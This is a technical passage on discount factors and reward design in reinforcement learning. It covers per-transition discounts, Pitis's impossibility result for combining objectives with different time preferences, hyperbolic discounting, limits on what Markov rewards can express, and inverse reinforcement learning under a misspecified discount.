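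In the other example, an agent can move and collect a reward of 1, or wait and receive nothing. Without discounting, waiting one step and then acting optimally is also worth 1, so both actions have the same value. An agent that picks any action with the highest action value may therefore wait forever and get nothing. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step is worth only 0.99, so the agent moves at once. The undiscounted total violates horizon continuity here because moving after any finite wait is worth 1, but waiting forever is worth 0.

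Lee and Ryu prove that policy gradient methods, which improve the policy directly rather than through action values, can still work at γ = 1 if the policy gives every action a positive probability. Neural networks usually produce such policies. If no reward is negative, their values can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. If some rewards are negative, this may be impossible, as in the first example, where every such policy has value −1 and the optimum is 0.

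Discounting also limits the noise in the total reward. If each reward carries independent noise of the same variance, the variance of a discounted total at γ = 0.99 is never more than about 50 times that of a single reward. Without discounting, it is 1,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm while it searched for a hidden string of bits. The searches differed greatly in length, and a conventional discount factor reduced performance. Setting γ to 1 solved this for a variant of DQN, but PPO had problems with variance.

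### A discount for each transition

White's *Unifying Task Specification* separates the environment from the task. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities. The task consists of the policies under consideration, the rewards, a discount γ(s,a,s′) for each transition, and a weight for how much the designer cares about performance from each state. One environment can then serve many tasks. In an office, for example, one robot can learn to reach the kitchen and another the conference room.

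A discount of 0 on a transition ends a task without ending the agent's interaction with the environment. White gives an example with three states in a row, where every step gives a reward of −1. Going right from the third state completes the task and returns the agent to the first state. The designer only has to set the discount to 0 on that transition and to 1 on all others. Rewards after the return then have no effect on the value of completing the task.

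The discount has to depend on the transition, not just on the state. If entering the first state always had a discount of 0, going left from the second state would also count as finishing. That move would have a value of −1, but it is a detour, and its real value is −4 for an agent that goes right from then on. White shows that adding a state for each combination of state, action and next state can fix this, but the number of states grows quickly. Three states with two actions become up to 21 states, and 100 states with four actions become up to 40,100.

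Pitis's multiplier Γ(s,a) fits this scheme as a discount that doesn't depend on the next state, except that White allows no discount above 1. Using it requires only a small change to a learning algorithm. Where Q-learning would aim for the reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state, it now aims for

R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)·max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. With Pitis's rewards and multipliers on the cliff, the solution reproduces the designer's optimal utilities.

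No multiplier on the cliff exceeds 0.9, so each round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, just as with a constant γ. White's convergence result also covers tasks in which some discounts equal 1. It assumes finitely many states and actions, along with the requirements from the previous section, such as a unique long-run distribution over states. Finally, it requires that any estimate that is zero in every state the designer cares about also be zero in the other states, because otherwise errors could persist there.

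These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the estimated values of a given policy to converge. For example, an agent that always stays on its current path has a different long-run distribution on each of the three paths. White's conditions therefore fail, but the simpler argument from the largest multiplier still applies.

If the training software accepts only a constant discount, a designer can set it to 1 and reproduce the effect of Γ by ending the episode with probability 1 − Γ(s,a) after each step. This works because, as White shows, when discounts are random, only their expected value affects the policy's value. On the high path, where Γ is 0.5, each step would have a 50% chance of ending the episode. Random termination makes the returns noisier, and it can't reproduce a multiplier above 1.

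### The taxi experiment

White tested different discounts in a simulated taxi task on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one platform and deliver them to another. Every step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning adds a small penalty, which doubles with a passenger on board. The taxi can therefore do better by approaching the passenger from a direction that avoids turns after the pickup.

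She compared three ways of treating the pickup as a subgoal:

| Discount | What the taxi does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on the pickup, 0.99 elsewhere | approaches from the better direction and delivers the passenger | −7.7 |
| 0 on the pickup | minimises turns before the pickup, then needs more expensive ones | −8 |
| 0 whenever the taxi is at the source platform with the passenger | picks up the passenger but keeps returning to the platform | no delivery |

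The first two routes have the same number of moves, so the difference of 0.3 comes entirely from turning. The third taxi fails for the same reason as the agent that went left in the row of three states. Each return to the platform cuts off all later penalties, so going back appears to carry a smaller total penalty than driving to the destination.

The discount of 0.1 on the pickup is meant to make the problem easier to solve, and doesn't imply that anyone cares only a tenth as much about the second half of the trip. It works here because a small weight is enough to choose the better approach, but it could fail with other rewards. Ignoring the 0.99, the taxi will take an approach that loses 1 more before the pickup only if it saves more than 10 afterwards. A designer who uses such subgoals therefore needs to check the size of the trade-offs, just as with a constant γ.

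White also tried a range of constant discounts, counting deliveries and turning penalties over 100 steps in 5,000 runs. Numerical imprecision led to worse policies, although a constant discount should in theory lead to the better route. With several of the constants, the taxi never got close enough to the passenger to pick them up. White attributes these results to the small differences between routes, which are hard to detect in a long sum of negative rewards.

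The error factor in the previous section comes from her other results table. It fell from about 91 to about 10 when she added terminations close to a tenth of the states. Using 0 or 0.1 on the pickup made no difference to it. Increasing λ, which makes the algorithm rely more on observed rewards and less on its own estimates, had a much stronger effect than most of the changes to the discount. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 reduced the factor almost as much as the added terminations did, without changing the task. A designer who wants to lower the discount only to make learning easier should try such settings first.

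### Asking the designer for the multipliers

Variable discounts are easy to use once they have been supplied, and in some tasks the designer can look them up. Sargent and Stachurski describe a manager who values a dollar of profit next year at 1/(1 + r) dollars this year, where r is the interest rate. If r is 5% in a boom and 2% in a recession, the discounts are about 0.952 and 0.980.

For most tasks the designer has to judge how much of the gap between two later plans remains one step earlier. The answer depends on how long a step lasts. A multiplier of 0.9 per second becomes about 0.9895 per tenth of a second, because the multipliers for ten steps have to multiply to 0.9. An engineer who makes the controller ten times faster but leaves the multiplier at 0.9 has changed the preference to a multiplier of about 0.35 per second. The rewards have to change as well. Staying on the low path for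 one second has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.9, so with steps of a tenth of a second, the reward per step has to be about 1.05 to keep the utility at 100.

Shorter steps also push the multipliers towards 1, where even the difference between 0.990 and 0.991 matters. Few people could say which of those two values describes them better. It is slightly easier to think about how many steps a gap takes to halve, which is 69 at 0.990 and 77 at 0.991.

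Pitis suggests asking instead for the successor representation from the previous section, which gives the total weight of all visits to each state under a given policy. For example, the designer could consider an agent that never leaves the middle path and ask how much its utility would rise if every step there carried a bonus of 1. If the answer is 8, the multiplier is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and if it is 9, about 0.889. A 10% error in the answer is now a 10% error in the worth of a constant stream, however close the multiplier is to 1.

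The same idea works when the agent moves between states. Under "jump at once", with Pitis's multipliers, the weighted numbers of visits are:

| Start | High path | Middle path | Low path |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that starts in the middle reaches the low path one step later, so the multiplier on that jump is 9/10. The multiplier on the jump from the high path is 8.1/9 = 0.9, which has to match the 0.9 entry in the first row. If the designer said 7 instead of 8.1, that answer would imply a multiplier of 7/9 while the first-row entry implied 0.9, and the designer would know that one of them was wrong. In general, if M is the table written as a matrix, the multipliers times the transition probabilities are ΓT = I − M⁻¹.

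The answers to these questions differ from policy to policy. They also depend on the transition probabilities, so an engineer who improves the machine has to ask some of the questions again, whereas Γ would stay the same. Pitis suggests the method but didn't test whether people answer these questions more consistently than direct ones.

### What each option preserves

A designer who changes the discount can keep the old rewards, rebuild them for the new γ from the optimal utilities, or use the rewards and multipliers that match the preferences. With rebuilt rewards, the designer can choose γ to speed up learning or to make the values of non-optimal policies less misleading. The last column of the table gives the value of staying high on the cliff forever, a policy with a utility of 50. The first row uses the rewards that Pitis paired with his multipliers.

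| Option | Best policy | Values of the best policy | Ranking of other policies | What the designer needs | Staying high forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New γ, old rewards | preserved only while γ stays in a range with the same optimal policies | change | may change | a check that γ is in that range | 250 at γ = 0.9, and wrongly optimal |
| New γ, rebuilt rewards | preserved at every γ | preserved | preserved for a single departure from the best policy; otherwise may be reversed | the utility of every action followed by the best policy | −30 at γ = 0.9 |
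| Matching R and Γ | preserved | preserved | preserved | a reward and a multiplier for every state and action, and an algorithm that accepts them | 50 |

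## Preferences that depend on history or mix different time horizons

A reward and a multiplier for every state and action can match any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms. But adding together two objectives that discount the future at different rates can break the axioms, even if each objective satisfies all seven. No discount function over the existing states and actions then gives the right utilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with the example of a person who chooses between work and play each day.

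### The procrastinator

A day of play gives a reward of 0.5. Its discount factor is also 0.5, because tomorrow's fun counts for much less than today's. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work arrive late anyway. The utility of a plan is the sum of the two discounted totals:

| Plan | From play | From work | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
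| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9·0.3 = 0.27, so working tomorrow is better. But someone who makes a new plan tomorrow, with the same preferences, will again find play worth 0.5 and work worth 0.3, and will play again. This happens every day, so they end up with the worst plan in the table. Foresight doesn't help, because today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's, and someone who knows they will play tomorrow still gains by playing today.

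A designer can recognise this case by checking dynamic consistency. Before a day of play, following it with work forever is better than following it with one more day of play and then work (3.20 against 3.18). After that day, starting work immediately is worse than playing one more day first (3.00 against 3.20).

A variable multiplier can't fix this. The example has only one state, so play has a single reward R and a single positive multiplier Γ. If playing once before working is better than working at once, then R + Γ·3.20 is greater than R + Γ·3.00. Playing twice would then be better than playing once, which contradicts the table.

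### Why one discount cannot serve both objectives

Adding the two totals may look like a careless way to combine them. Pitis proves that no other method does better if it has to meet these conditions:

- *Expected utility*: each objective, and the combined preference, satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- *Dynamic consistency*: each objective, and the combined preference, satisfies this axiom too.
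- *Pareto indifference*: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
- *Technical conditions*: the method works for any objectives that satisfy the first two conditions, including objectives with different discounts, and every objective can affect the result.

The impossibility theorem states that no method meets all of them if the agent has three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

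The proof starts from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Given expected utility and Pareto indifference, the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state. The technical conditions only rule out weights of zero, and Pitis allows negative weights so that a designer can count a sociopath's preferences against a plan.

The rest of the proof shows that the combined discount would have to equal each objective's own. The numbers for work and play illustrate this. Recall that a multiplier is the fraction of the gap between two later plans that remains one step earlier. Compare "play one day, then work" with two lotteries:

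- A fair coin decides between playing forever and working forever. This gives 0.5 from play and 1.5 from work, against 0.5 and 2.7 for the plan. The gap of 1.2 comes entirely from work, so it shrinks to 1.08 one day earlier, and the combined multiplier must be 0.9.
- The person works forever with a probability of 90% and otherwise plays forever. This gives 0.1 from play and 2.7 from work. The gap of 0.4 now comes entirely from play, so it shrinks to 0.2, and the combined multiplier must be 0.5.

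If the discounts are equal, the conflict disappears and a weighted sum of the rewards works. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that should apply to every reward. Adopting one would also resolve the conflict, but it would overrule some of the preferences that people express. He leaves this question open, along with what to do when people disagree about probabilities, though Harsanyi's theorem assumes that they agree.

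People can also disagree when they want the same rewards. In an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), one agent collects identical rewards for Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, and Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3. The best number of steps to wait before moving to the next state depends on their discount factors.

### Carrying the weights forward

The impossibility disappears if the weights may depend on history. Pitis proves that it is enough to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount after every step. The procrastinator starts with weights of 1 and 1, so after one day of play the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The two plans are then worth

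work forever: 0.9·3.00 = 2.70

play one more day, then work: 0.5·0.5 + 0.9·2.70 = 2.68

Work is now better, so the person sticks to the original plan. Both utilities equal those from the day before (3.20 and 3.18) minus the 0.5 already collected.

The reward for play now depends on the past, so it is no longer a function of the original state and action. Pitis makes it one again by adding a variable yᵢ to the state for each objective i. The variable starts at 1, and each step changes it to

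yᵢ·Γᵢ(s,a)/Γ_Σ(s,a)

where Γᵢ is the objective's own discount and Γ_Σ is the combined one. The current weight is the initial weight times yᵢ. This is far cheaper than storing the whole history. Thirty days of work or play can follow more than a billion different sequences, but the agent only needs two numbers.

In this example, those numbers only count days, because the discounts are the same whether the person works or plays. Someone who worked on the first day by mistake would also have weights of 0.5 and 0.9 the next morning, and so would never play. The agent would need to remember its past actions only if the discounts depended on them.

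The theorem leaves Γ_Σ undetermined. It only requires that each new weight, multiplied by Γ_Σ, equal the old weight multiplied by Γᵢ. If the designer halves Γ_Σ and doubles all the new weights, every decision stays the same. Pitis mentions several ways to choose:

- Use the highest individual discount. Γ_Σ is then always 0.9, and the weights after one day are about 0.56 and 1.
- Make the weights add up to 1 at every step. If they start at one half each, Γ_Σ is 0.7 on the first day and about 0.76 on the second, and approaches 0.9.
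- Ask the designer to compare prospects that follow different histories, which the repair otherwise avoids.

He calls the choice a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Hyperbolic discounting

If the weights always add up to 1, Γ_Σ rises over time, as the multiplier does in hyperbolic discounting. A common form of hyperbolic discounting gives a reward received after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the multipliers from one step to the next are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

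Robert Strotz showed that people who discount like this make plans that later look wrong to them, even if they learn nothing new. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts this result. It also describes David Laibson's simpler, quasi-hyperbolic form of discounting, which discounts the immediate future more heavily than later periods. Even people who foresee their own changes of mind save less under Laibson's form than they would with a constant discount.

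Including the time in the state makes the original plan consistent again. The multiplier at time t is then (1 + kt)/(1 + k(t + 1)), and ordinary algorithms can use it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier attempt by Fedus and colleagues to use hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning for overlooking the need for time-dependent policies. In an experimental comparison, a method that takes time into account reached high returns faster than the earlier method and outperformed it.

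### Whose preferences count later

With either the clock or the weights, the agent follows its first-day preferences forever, a problem economists call first-period dictatorship. On the second day, a procrastinator with fresh weights would prefer to play, but the repaired agent works. Pitis accepts that dynamic consistency more or less means this, and that it is a poor rule for an agent that serves many generations.

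The alternatives have defects too. If the designer maximises the average utility of all the days' planners with a policy that never changes, the best choice is to work every day, which gives each planner 3.00. But one day of play at the start would raise the first planner's utility to 3.20 without lowering anyone else's. If the designer instead gives every generation some positive weight, a finite group of early generations still decides the outcome when there are infinitely many generations and utilities are bounded.

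Pitis suggests two compromises. In the first, each planner controls the agent for N steps, and then the weights return to their initial values. The planner loses little by this, because someone who plays one day and works for thirty has already collected 3.09. But the agent then plays once every N steps, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

He prefers *historical discounting*, which mixes old and new preferences at every step:

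new weight = η·(weight carried forward) + (1 − η)·(fresh weight)

With η = 1 the first planner rules forever, and with η = 0 the agent plans afresh every day. Pitis tests values in between on a procrastinator whose taste for play changes over the first ten steps. By the end, play is only rewarding after a long enough break, and it has a discount factor of 0.9, like work. A selection of his results:

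| η | Best schedule | Utility by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98 the first planner loses only 0.002, and the agent still adopts the new preferences eventually. This leaves the people in between worse off, because their taste has changed by step 10 but they get no more play until after step 50. At η = 0.5 the first planner would have been better off working every day.

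The undetermined Γ_Σ matters here because it sets the size of the old weights relative to the fresh ones. In the original example, where preferences don't change, if Γ_Σ is 0.9, the agent works on the second day only if η is above 0.9. If Γ_Σ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.83. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore has to justify both η and Γ_Σ.

### Sets of policies that no reward selects

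History can matter even with a single objective. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who describes a task as a set of acceptable policies. The reward should make all of these policies optimal and no others. It must also be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step.

One of their tasks is to always move in the same direction on a grid. "Always left" and "always up" are both acceptable, so suppose both are optimal from every square. Then left and up are both optimal actions in every square, so an agent that zigzags between them is also optimal, even though it fails the task. This argument uses only the Bellman equation, so it applies to any constant γ and also to a multiplier for each state and action.

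It also covers the smallest example, in which there are two states with the same two actions and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. Allowing the acceptable policies to differ in value, as long as they are better than all others, doesn't help. Changing the action in one state would then make either acceptable policy worse, so both would be optimal, and so would choosing the same action in both states.

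According to Bowling and colleagues, the two-state task violates Temporal γ-Indifference because the better action in the second state depends on the action taken in the first. Including the relevant history in the state removes the violation. On the grid, the state can include the direction of the agent's first move, and the reward can be 1 for every move that repeats it.

Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the designer cares what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. Memory can't help in this case, because the agent has nothing to remember. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, as Pitis does with his axiom on unrealizable actions.

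In a finite environment with a known γ, a designer can test for these problems by computer. Abel and colleagues' algorithm calculates the discounted number of visits to each state under the acceptable policies and under policies that differ from one of them by a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and reports when no such reward exists.

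The experiments used random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### When a larger state helps

Bowling and colleagues supply a general way to tell whether more memory will help. Suppose the designer's preferences over lotteries of complete histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Every finite history then has a utility u, and the reward for a step can be the amount that it adds:

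u(history and new step) − u(history)

This reward may require the agent to remember everything, but a small summary is often enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one such summary, the reward machine, which keeps just enough memory to make a reward Markov again. In a mining task, for example, the machine records whether the agent has collected gold or platinum, then gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum when the agent reaches the market.

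If the preferences violate independence or continuity, no amount of memory will produce a suitable reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three classes of task with examples of both situations. The paper requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to identify the best one.

A risk-averse designer may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This preference is usually expressed by maximising the expectation of a concave function f of the total, such as its square root, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce f of the total for every possible trajectory, because any reward that ranks all trajectories in the same order as the original must have totals equal to the original totals multiplied by a positive constant,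 plus another constant.

They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only one route and so already records the history. This suggests a repair for tasks that end and have no discounting. The designer can add the running total to the state and give a reward of f(new total) − f(old total) at each step.

A penalty on variance, by contrast, violates the independence axiom. If a designer scores policies by their mean return minus three times its variance, a guaranteed return of 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed return of 0 scores 0, but a coin toss between them scores −0.25. Because the designer prefers 1 to 0, independence requires them to prefer the coin toss to a guaranteed 0, but they prefer the guaranteed 0.

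Bowling and colleagues say that a larger state overcomes this problem in an example where the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other value, so the total is always 1. The larger state corrects which policy is ranked best, but not how all the others are ranked.

**Several objectives.** Skalse and Abate prove that if all objectives share a discount factor, a Markov reward can combine them only as a weighted sum. Suppose a designer has two objectives and scores each policy by the lower of its two expected totals. A policy with totals of 1 and 0 scores 0, and so does one with 0 and 1, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5. This violates independence, so no Markov reward can express the preference, even with a larger state. If the designer takes the lower total within each run and then averages over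 runs, the coin toss scores 0, and a Markov reward can express the preference once the state includes both running totals.

The same distinction applies to the designer who limits broken parcels. A limit on the expected number can't be written as a reward, but a rule that later deliveries earn nothing once two parcels have broken can be, if the state includes a count of broken parcels. Some designers may care about both averages and single runs. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that non-linear effects can occur on different timescales within one problem, and that the main multi-objective methods don't allow for this.

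A designer who always puts safety before speed, however small the difference in safety, violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces the single reward with a list of rewards in order of priority, where a later reward matters only when the earlier ones are tied. It shows that optimal policies keep many of their usual properties under such a list, but not under constraints on expected totals.

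A designer may want a robot always to be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. The robot's history doesn't show whether it could have returned, so remembering more of the past can't replace knowing the environment. In a known environment, the designer can penalise entering any state from which the robot can't return. But the choice of penalised states will be wrong in an environment with different transitions. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward can express a modal task in all environments, except in trivial cases.

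They sketch an algorithm in which the agent learns a separate value function for getting back to the start and uses it to calculate its main reward. They expect the algorithm to find an optimal policy in small problems, but they haven't implemented it.

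## Inferring the objective from observed behaviour

A designer who can't state utilities, rewards or multipliers may still be able to demonstrate the task. For example, many people can drive, but few could write down a reward for good driving. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes the demonstrator's policy and looks for a reward function that explains it. The algorithm needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people turn their rewards into actions. The simplest is that they act optimally for some known γ.

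### The rewards that explain a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They considered rewards R(s) that depend only on the current state. Their condition follows from the Bellman equation. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The values under the observed policy are then

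V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

The policy is optimal if no single departure from it raises the value. All actions in a state collect the same immediate reward, so only the next states matter, and P_πV must be at least P_aV in every state. The condition is therefore

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a. On the cliff, suppose someone always jumps at once, and write h, m and l for the rewards per step on the high, middle and low paths. At γ = 0.9 the condition reduces to two inequalities:

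m ≤ l

h ≤ 0.1·m + 0.9·l

Infinitely many rewards satisfy both, and they disagree about everything except the best policy:

| Reward per step (high, middle, low) | Value of staying high forever | Value of jumping to the middle and staying there |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in the last row makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour at all.

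Ng and Russell choose among the candidates by linear programming. Their method, as restated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. A limit on the size of each reward keeps the answer finite. On the cliff with a limit of 10, λ = 1.5 gives a reward of 10 on the low path and 0 elsewhere, while λ = 0.5 gives 10 on the low path and −10 elsewhere. Either way, staying high has the same value as getting stuck in the middle. The designer's utilities for these plans are 50 and −2, and nothing in the observed behaviour could have corrected the error.

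### What the behaviour leaves out

For each γ, Theorem 6 gives exactly one reward, whereas Ng and Russell's condition gives a set of them. Pitis explains that his theorem starts from completely specified preferences, while behaviour specifies them only partly. If an agent always jumps at once, we can infer that waiting is no better, but a loss of 0.01 from waiting would explain the behaviour as well as the designer's loss of 10.

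People who make mistakes reveal more about their objective than people who always act optimally, provided they make worse mistakes less often. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q*(s,a)), where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With β = 0.1, someone who loses 10 by waiting waits 27% of the time, and someone who loses 20 waits 12% of the time. The frequencies therefore show the relative sizes of the losses, but not their scale. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), if the behavioural model is right, any reward that perfectly fits such data ranks all policies correctly.

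On the cliff, a model with a constant γ is wrong, but no number of observations there can reveal the mistake. Suppose the agent chooses noisily according to the designer's U*(s,a). One step of delay lowers utility by 10 on both the high and middle paths, so the agent delays equally often on each. For any constant γ, the reward of the optimising MDP fits these frequencies perfectly, yet under that reward, getting stuck in the middle ranks above staying high forever.

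The mistake is harmless if the aim is only to copy the observed behaviour, but it matters if the environment changes. Suppose a fence now blocks the jump to the low path. The designer wants the agent to stay high, but under the inferred reward, jumping to the middle is worth 10 more at every γ. An agent trained on that reward will jump and get stuck. Even without a fence, the inferred reward would mislead weak learners and designers comparing half-trained agents, as in the optimising MDP.

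Rewards that depend on the next state create another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

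### When the assumed discount is wrong

An analyst must usually assume a γ too, and Skalse and Abate note that estimates of people's discount rates vary widely. The machine from the opening section shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose an operator usually runs it gently, and the frequency of hard runs implies that each one loses 1.5. The accounts show that a gentle run earns 6 and a repair costs 4, so the analyst only has to infer x, the reward for a hard run.

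A working machine is worth 10 more than a broken one at every γ, and a hard run breaks it half the time. The loss is therefore 6 + 5γ − x. Setting it to 1.5 gives

x = 4.5 + 5γ

Now take the improved machine from earlier, which a hard run breaks only one time in four. The analyst wants to know whether the operator should still run it gently:

| Assumed γ | Inferred reward for a hard run | Gain from one hard run, old machine | Gain from one hard run, improved machine |
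|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 9.45 | −1.5 | 0.975 |

Every row explains the old behaviour equally well, but the advice for the improved machine changes at γ = 0.6.

Potential-based shaping makes this problem much worse. Shaping doesn't change how much better one action is than another, so standard behavioural models can't detect it. But it is neutral only at its own discount factor. If γ₁ is that factor and γ₂ is another, the addition to the reward is

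γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term doesn't change which policy is optimal at γ₂, which leaves (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′). With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, this remaining term is 10. If the original rewards are around 1, it can outweigh them and determine which policy is optimal.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect with an agent that can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. They add 990 to the reward for the step to s₁ and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. At γ = 0.99, this changes the return from the detour by 990 − 0.99·1,000 = 0, so the changes don't show in the agent's behaviour. At γ = 0.98, the return from the detour rises by 990 − 0.98·1,000 = 10.

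The residue can be as large as the rewards even when the potential is far below 1,000. Ng and colleagues favoured the optimal value as the potential, and a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. With that potential, the same small error in γ leaves a residue of up to 1, compared with only 0.01 for a potential of 1.

### How wrong the inferred reward can be

To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate use the *STARC distance* between two rewards. It depends on the transition probabilities and on a discount factor, and takes four steps to compute:

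1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average.
2. Pick the one with the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Divide it by its length (unless that is zero), so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.
4. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between the two results.

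A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose under one reward by switching to a policy that scores higher under the other. The only choice that matters on the machine is between a gentle run and a hard run, so the distance is 0 if two rewards favour the same run and 1 if they favour different ones. At γ = 0.9, the distance between the inferred rewards of 7 and 9 for a hard run is 0 on the old machine and 1 on the improved one.

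Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4 concerns an analyst who assumes γ₁ when the observed person uses γ₂. It applies under these conditions:

- γ₁ and γ₂ differ, by however little.
- The behavioural model predicts the same policy before and after shaping with its own discount factor. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality both meet this condition, and so does maximum causal entropy, a model in which people trade some reward for randomness.
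- In at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next states.
- The states and actions are finite in number, every state is reachable, and any reward function is possible.

The analyst then cannot guarantee that the inferred reward lies within a distance ε of the true one for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor is used to measure the distance. A guarantee in this sense must also hold when the analyst's model is correct, and the model must be able to explain every policy the person might follow.

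The proof uses a reward that is pure shaping at γ₁ or γ₂, but not at the discount factor used to measure distance. This reward and its negative produce the same behaviour, but the distance between them is 1, so whatever reward the analyst infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. This makes 0.5 a lower bound on the worst-case error, not an upper bound. If the distance uses a different discount factor from the analyst's, the proof rules out any error guarantee below 1.

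Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which slightly overstates the difference. By their definition, orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

The theorem describes an unusual worst case. A person whose reward is pure shaping at their own discount factor is indifferent between all actions, so their behaviour reveals nothing. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one such pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the inference works for most others. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards, for example to simple ones, might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward stays in the restricted set. Some parameter errors are also harmless. For example, misjudging β in the Boltzmann model only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

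Experimental results are less discouraging than the theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2021 Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors got smaller as the models improved. This finding is not a direct measurement of the effect of a slightly wrong γ.

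### People who do not discount at a constant rate

The analyst's model may also be wrong in kind, because people often seem to discount hyperbolically. An example in Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, has a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the task. A reward after t steps has a weight of 1/(1 + t), so at the start the full plan is worth

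−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

The person therefore buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

An analyst who assumes a constant γ and knows that going home is worth 0 can explain this behaviour only by giving the purchase a reward of at least 0. The analyst would conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships they never use.

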